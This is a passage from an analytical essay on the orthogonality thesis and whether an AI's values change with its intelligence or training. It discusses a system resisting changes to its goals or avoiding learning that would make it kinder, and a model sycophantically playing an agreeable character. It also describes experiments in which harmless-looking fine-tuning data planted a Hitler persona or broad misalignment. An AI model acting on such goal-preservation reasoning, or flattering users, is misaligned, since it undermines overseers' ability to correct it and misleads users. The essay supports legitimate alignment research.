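Strong orthogonality is easier to challenge, because it is a claim about how hard different agents would be to build. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected it in favour of what she calls the obliqueness thesis. She argued that an agent's values tend to change as it gets smarter, but that different agents don't all end up with the same values. On this view, agents don't divide neatly into values that stay fixed as they become more intelligent and beliefs that converge on the same answers.

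One of her arguments is that real agents can't calculate the expected utility of everything they might do, so agents of modest intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Someone could charge it a penny each time to swap its juice for coffee, the coffee for tea, and the tea for juice, leaving it with the drink it started with and three pence less. A more intelligent agent would tend to get rid of such cycles, so intelligence and values are related.

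But this restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. The agent can break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each reversal gives it a different favourite drink. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips is as consistent as one that wants only staples. As one of Taylor's readers replied, an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any consistent set of values that fits a realistic picture of the world. Her argument shows that very high intelligence is hard to combine with muddled preferences, but it gives no reason to think that a clever agent would stop wanting paperclips.

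A second argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different versions of the algorithm can end up assigning them different probabilities. These probabilities still change as the algorithm makes them consistent with one another, even though they might seem like values because reasoning doesn't settle them. It is also hard to know in advance which statements these are. Taylor therefore sees no way to divide the algorithm into a part that converges and a part that never changes.

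This is a good model of how opinions can depend partly on reasoning and partly on where someone started. However, logical induction only forms beliefs. An engineer could use it to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, and write a separate program to carry out the plan with the highest estimate. The algorithm's reasoning would change the estimates but not the rule for choosing between plans. Taylor could reply that the system must also judge what counts as a paperclip, and that this judgment may change. Taylor could also reply that a powerful process inside the part that forms beliefs could develop aims of its own and take over the system, as critics might fear with Bengio's predictor. One reader was confident that agents could design defences against this. Even if they couldn't, only one way of separating beliefs from goals would have failed, and others might still work.

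Her argument from changes of ontology is probably the strongest. An ontology is an agent's account of what kinds of things exist, and goals are naturally stated in terms of one. Suppose a machine has the goal of protecting fish, and it classes whales as fish. It then learns that whales are mammals. It could stop protecting whales, start protecting all sea creatures, or go on protecting whatever it used to call a fish. Each of these is arguably its old goal, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right. Physics raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a theory of particles has no terms for fish or paperclips. If intelligence changes an agent's ontology, and its goals depend on its ontology, then its goals also depend on its intelligence.

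The usual reply is that the agent could translate its goal, since a new theory that explains everything the old one did should have some way to describe what the old goal was about. Taylor agrees that this would be easy if the new theory only added detail, but relativity does more than add detail to Newton's physics. The agent could look for the translation that distorts its goal least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and she thinks choosing a measure is itself a matter of preference. Another reader thought her failure to find a satisfactory method was very weak evidence that none exists.

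A Humean can accept most of this argument. The fact that whales are mammals doesn't determine what the machine protects, so something else in the machine must. But the argument is a problem for strong orthogonality if some goals are harder to translate than others. Taylor suggests that the concept of a paperclip is most natural for agents of about human intelligence. A superintelligence could keep the concept anyway, as physicists still use the concept of a chair, but keeping it might take extra work.

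Taylor also argues that thinking makes people's values more systematic, because they notice that cases they had treated differently are alike in every way that matters. A man who gives only to flood victims in his own country might decide that distance is irrelevant and start giving abroad. She finds it hard to explain such changes as new beliefs combined with fixed values. But a Humean can say that the man already wanted to treat like cases alike. A paperclip maximiser might also notice symmetries, and conclude that a paperclip in another galaxy is worth as much as one here. It is also unclear how much thinking changes people's values, since the people who spend the most time on this kind of argument are probably the ones who like it.

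Finally, Taylor uses Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips to argue against him. We would make paperclips in that story only because we believed the aliens would pay, and a more intelligent person might change her mind about which aliens to trust. Here a belief takes the place of a desire, and beliefs do depend on intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the story, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no belief about payment to revise, so it might pursue them more steadily than we would.

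Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which would mean that intelligence almost determines values, though she admits that it isn't clear what the number measures. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Taylor's arguments give good reasons to doubt that the angle is exactly 90 degrees, but we can't tell from them which guess is closer.

### Would simpler beliefs mean simpler goals?

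On a related view, an agent's goals and beliefs are not represented in clearly distinct ways. In people, at least, having a goal often seems much like deeply believing that achieving it would be good. More intelligent agents tend to represent the world more compactly, as Newton did when he explained falling apples and orbiting planets with the same law. If goals and beliefs are the same sort of representation, whatever pressure simplifies the beliefs should simplify the goals too. That could be very bad for us, because the simplest goals may be ones like filling the universe with copies of some tiny shape.

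This view is compatible with weak orthogonality, since it concerns what intelligent agents will probably want. But greater intelligence may make goals more complex, not simpler, because it lets agents represent things they couldn't represent before. A great mathematician may understand calculus more compactly than a student, but he also wants to prove theorems that the student can't state. People have more complex goals than dogs do, and dogs have more complex goals than single-celled organisms. An agent might also find a shorter description of its goal without changing the goal, as a postcode can replace a long set of directions to the same house.

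### The dispute over selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts Taylor's thesis and goes further. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it argues that when AI systems improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake will have an advantage over those that value something like paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between its best theory of the world and the everyday idea of a paperclip. It would also have to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that have neither burden.

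The standard reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science for now because it knows science will lead to more paperclips later. According to the essay, this is true but doesn't show which agents will win in the long run.

A small burden matters more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10% a year, while a paperclip maximiser's grow by 9.9% because of the extra work. If they start together with equal resources, the first agent will have about two and a half times as much as the second after 1,000 years. But if the paperclip maximiser had started ten years earlier, it would still be slightly ahead. The essay treats this kind of early lead as the crux, since an agent that got far enough ahead could stop anyone else from competing. It argues that even an agent without rivals would have to think hard to stay in control. That is probably true, but the agent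 could do that thinking for the sake of paperclips.

Competition also may not favour intelligence so strongly. One critic pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple AI systems that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few clever ones.

Other critics thought the essay argued against the wrong claim. One said that strong orthogonality is about how hard it would be for someone who deeply understood intelligence to design an agent with a given goal. It doesn't say that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, which is obviously false. This seems right about competition, but it doesn't answer the whole essay. Yudkowsky says it would contradict orthogonality if an agent had special difficulty making sure it kept pursuing its goal and an agent with nicer goals did not. The difficulty of translating and protecting a goal is therefore relevant,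 if it is real and varies from goal to goal.

Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to protect their goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that more people would die if he took it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. These examples show why an agent would want to keep its goals, but not that it would know how. A network that can't find its own goals among billions of weights might change them by accident whenever it trained itself further.

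The essay lists several results that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep pursuing their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Fine-tuning experiments like those on insecure code don't test for either result, because the models in them weren't improving themselves or competing.

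### Can an argument change what a network wants?

The no-compelling-arguments claim, like weak orthogonality, is only about which minds are possible. Even if an argument changed what every existing network wanted, the claim would still be true, because somebody could build a network whose wants the argument wouldn't change. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the claim but rejects strong orthogonality.

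Entanglement matters more when we ask whether an argument could persuade a particular system. In *Orthogonality*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a superintelligence that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and predict which jokes people would find funny, but it would use this knowledge only to make more cubes. They accept that we can sometimes persuade a person that she values the wrong things, because she also has views about what is worth valuing, and we may share them. The cube maximiser has no such views to appeal to.

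A language model may resemble a person in this respect, because it has learned from the writing of people who changed their minds about right and wrong. But if a model changes its moral verdict after reading an argument, we can't be sure that its basic values have changed. Suppose it first says that boiling lobsters alive is fine, then reads an argument that lobsters feel pain and says that boiling them alive is wrong. It may have objected to causing pain all along and learned a new fact, as with Hume's fruit. It may also have started to play a character who agrees with users.

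To find out whether the reasoning matters, a researcher could add an obvious mistake to the argument. If the flawed version worked just as well, the model would probably be responding to something else, such as the user's confidence. If only the sound version worked, she could then ask about a new case where the facts were already clear, to see whether the model cared about anything new. In ordinary use, though, an argument affects only a model's activations, so its influence ends with the conversation unless something stores the argument or a developer trains the model on it.

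Training can change a model's values without giving it any reason to change them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans discussed an experiment in which his team trained a model on only 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. Together the facts pointed to Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Liking a certain composer is no reason to want what Hitler wanted. The facts served as clues to who was speaking, and the model took on the rest of the character.

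If a network's values and beliefs are entangled, a good argument could improve its values, but a bad argument, or text with no argument at all, could corrupt them.

### Would a system that learns more become better?

Even if a system's values change with its beliefs, learning more of the truth won't necessarily make it more moral. Entanglement means that its concern for others changes as it gains knowledge, but that concern could shrink rather than grow. The arguments above suggest that its values might move in other directions, towards simpler goals or towards intelligence for its own sake, and neither has much to do with kindness.

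In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends orthogonality and challenges those who expect a smart AI to work out the right morality: they should give positive arguments for this instead of assuming it. The best argument probably starts from what we know about people. We expect education to make people better as well as better informed, and many cruelties have depended on false beliefs, such as that a neighbour was a witch. Language models learn from human writing, where knowledge may often go with honesty and concern for others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests it might be much harder to model social behaviour without some genuine sense of social responsibility. It also points out that most developers want AI systems with human-compatible motives and will try to build them.

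Experiments on fine-tuned models offer some further support. Training a model in one kind of bad behaviour can bring out many others, and Qureshi and Evans discuss the possibility that good behaviour generalises too. Something like this happened in *Alignment Pretraining*, where synthetic stories about good AIs improved models' answers even to questions that no story had covered. If a model already has a decent character, learning more might help it act on that character more wisely.

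But the examples from human life depend partly on what people already want. A man who stops believing in witches stops persecuting his neighbour if he never wanted to hurt innocent people, but a swindler who learns more about psychology becomes a better swindler. A language model that learns more about people gets better at portraying both saints and swindlers. Even if more knowledgeable human writers tend to be kinder, the same may not be true of a system that knows far more than any of them.

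Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the evidence from fine-tuning in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, and call it minor good news. If training a model to behave well in one respect makes it behave well in many others, then before AIs become dangerously capable, relatively weak ones may be more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected.

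*If Anyone Builds It* also rejects the idea that more intelligence would correct a bad goal. It describes birdlike aliens who think the correct number of stones in a nest is a prime number, so 13 is correct and 9 is not. These aliens aren't making a mistake about stones or numbers. If they became more intelligent, they would get better at recognising large primes, but they wouldn't discover that they should have cared about something else. Humans likewise wouldn't become interested in prime nests by learning more arithmetic.

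This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge alone makes a mind good. It is less effective against the more modest hope that a system with decent values will improve them as it learns. The aliens and the cube maximiser have strange goals only because the story gives them those goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that orthogonality doesn't imply anything about how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another. They argue separately that the way developers train AIs makes complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to produce. If they are right, a trained system will have few decent values to improve. If they are wrong, the modest hope still depends on whether a character learned from human text would guide a system in situations that no human writer has faced.

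A system might also resist being improved. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Gandhi would refuse to read a book that he expected to make him a murderer, just as he would refuse a pill that he expected to do so. If a system with bad goals noticed that some kinds of learning were making it kinder, it would have a reason to avoid them, at least when it could do without the knowledge.

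### Correcting values and adding knowledge

In practice, a developer needs to know whether she can correct a model's values without damaging its knowledge, and whether teaching it something new will change values she wants to keep.

Some of the evidence about correction is encouraging. Soligo (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice or text about extreme sports. Removing a direction in their activations that corresponded to misalignment made them behave well again. The same direction worked on models trained on different data. The directions found in different models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. This is what we would expect if the different kinds of training had all brought out the same bad character.

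But fine-tuning had only recently made these models misaligned, and values that a model has had for longer may be harder to remove. When Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference vector, for example, its choices hardly changed. A developer would also need to check what else the removal changed. A model that stopped giving bad medical advice because it had become reluctant to discuss medicine would pass a test of its values, but it would be much less useful to a doctor.

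Preventing the problem during training may be hard. Soligo reports that adding good advice on many other subjects to the bad medical advice didn't produce a model that was misaligned only about medicine.

Teaching a model new facts is risky because a developer may not recognise which ones will change its values. According to Qureshi, the 90 facts about soup, composers and so on would have passed even a very thorough safety audit, because each was harmless and none was political. A model's values could also change by accident. Suppose a company trains a model on its sales team's e-mails to teach it product prices. If the team routinely misleads customers, the model may learn to do so too, even if the developer removes every e-mail that contains a lie, because the rest still sound like the people who wrote them. The developer would need to test the model's values after the training, even though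 she meant to teach it only the prices.
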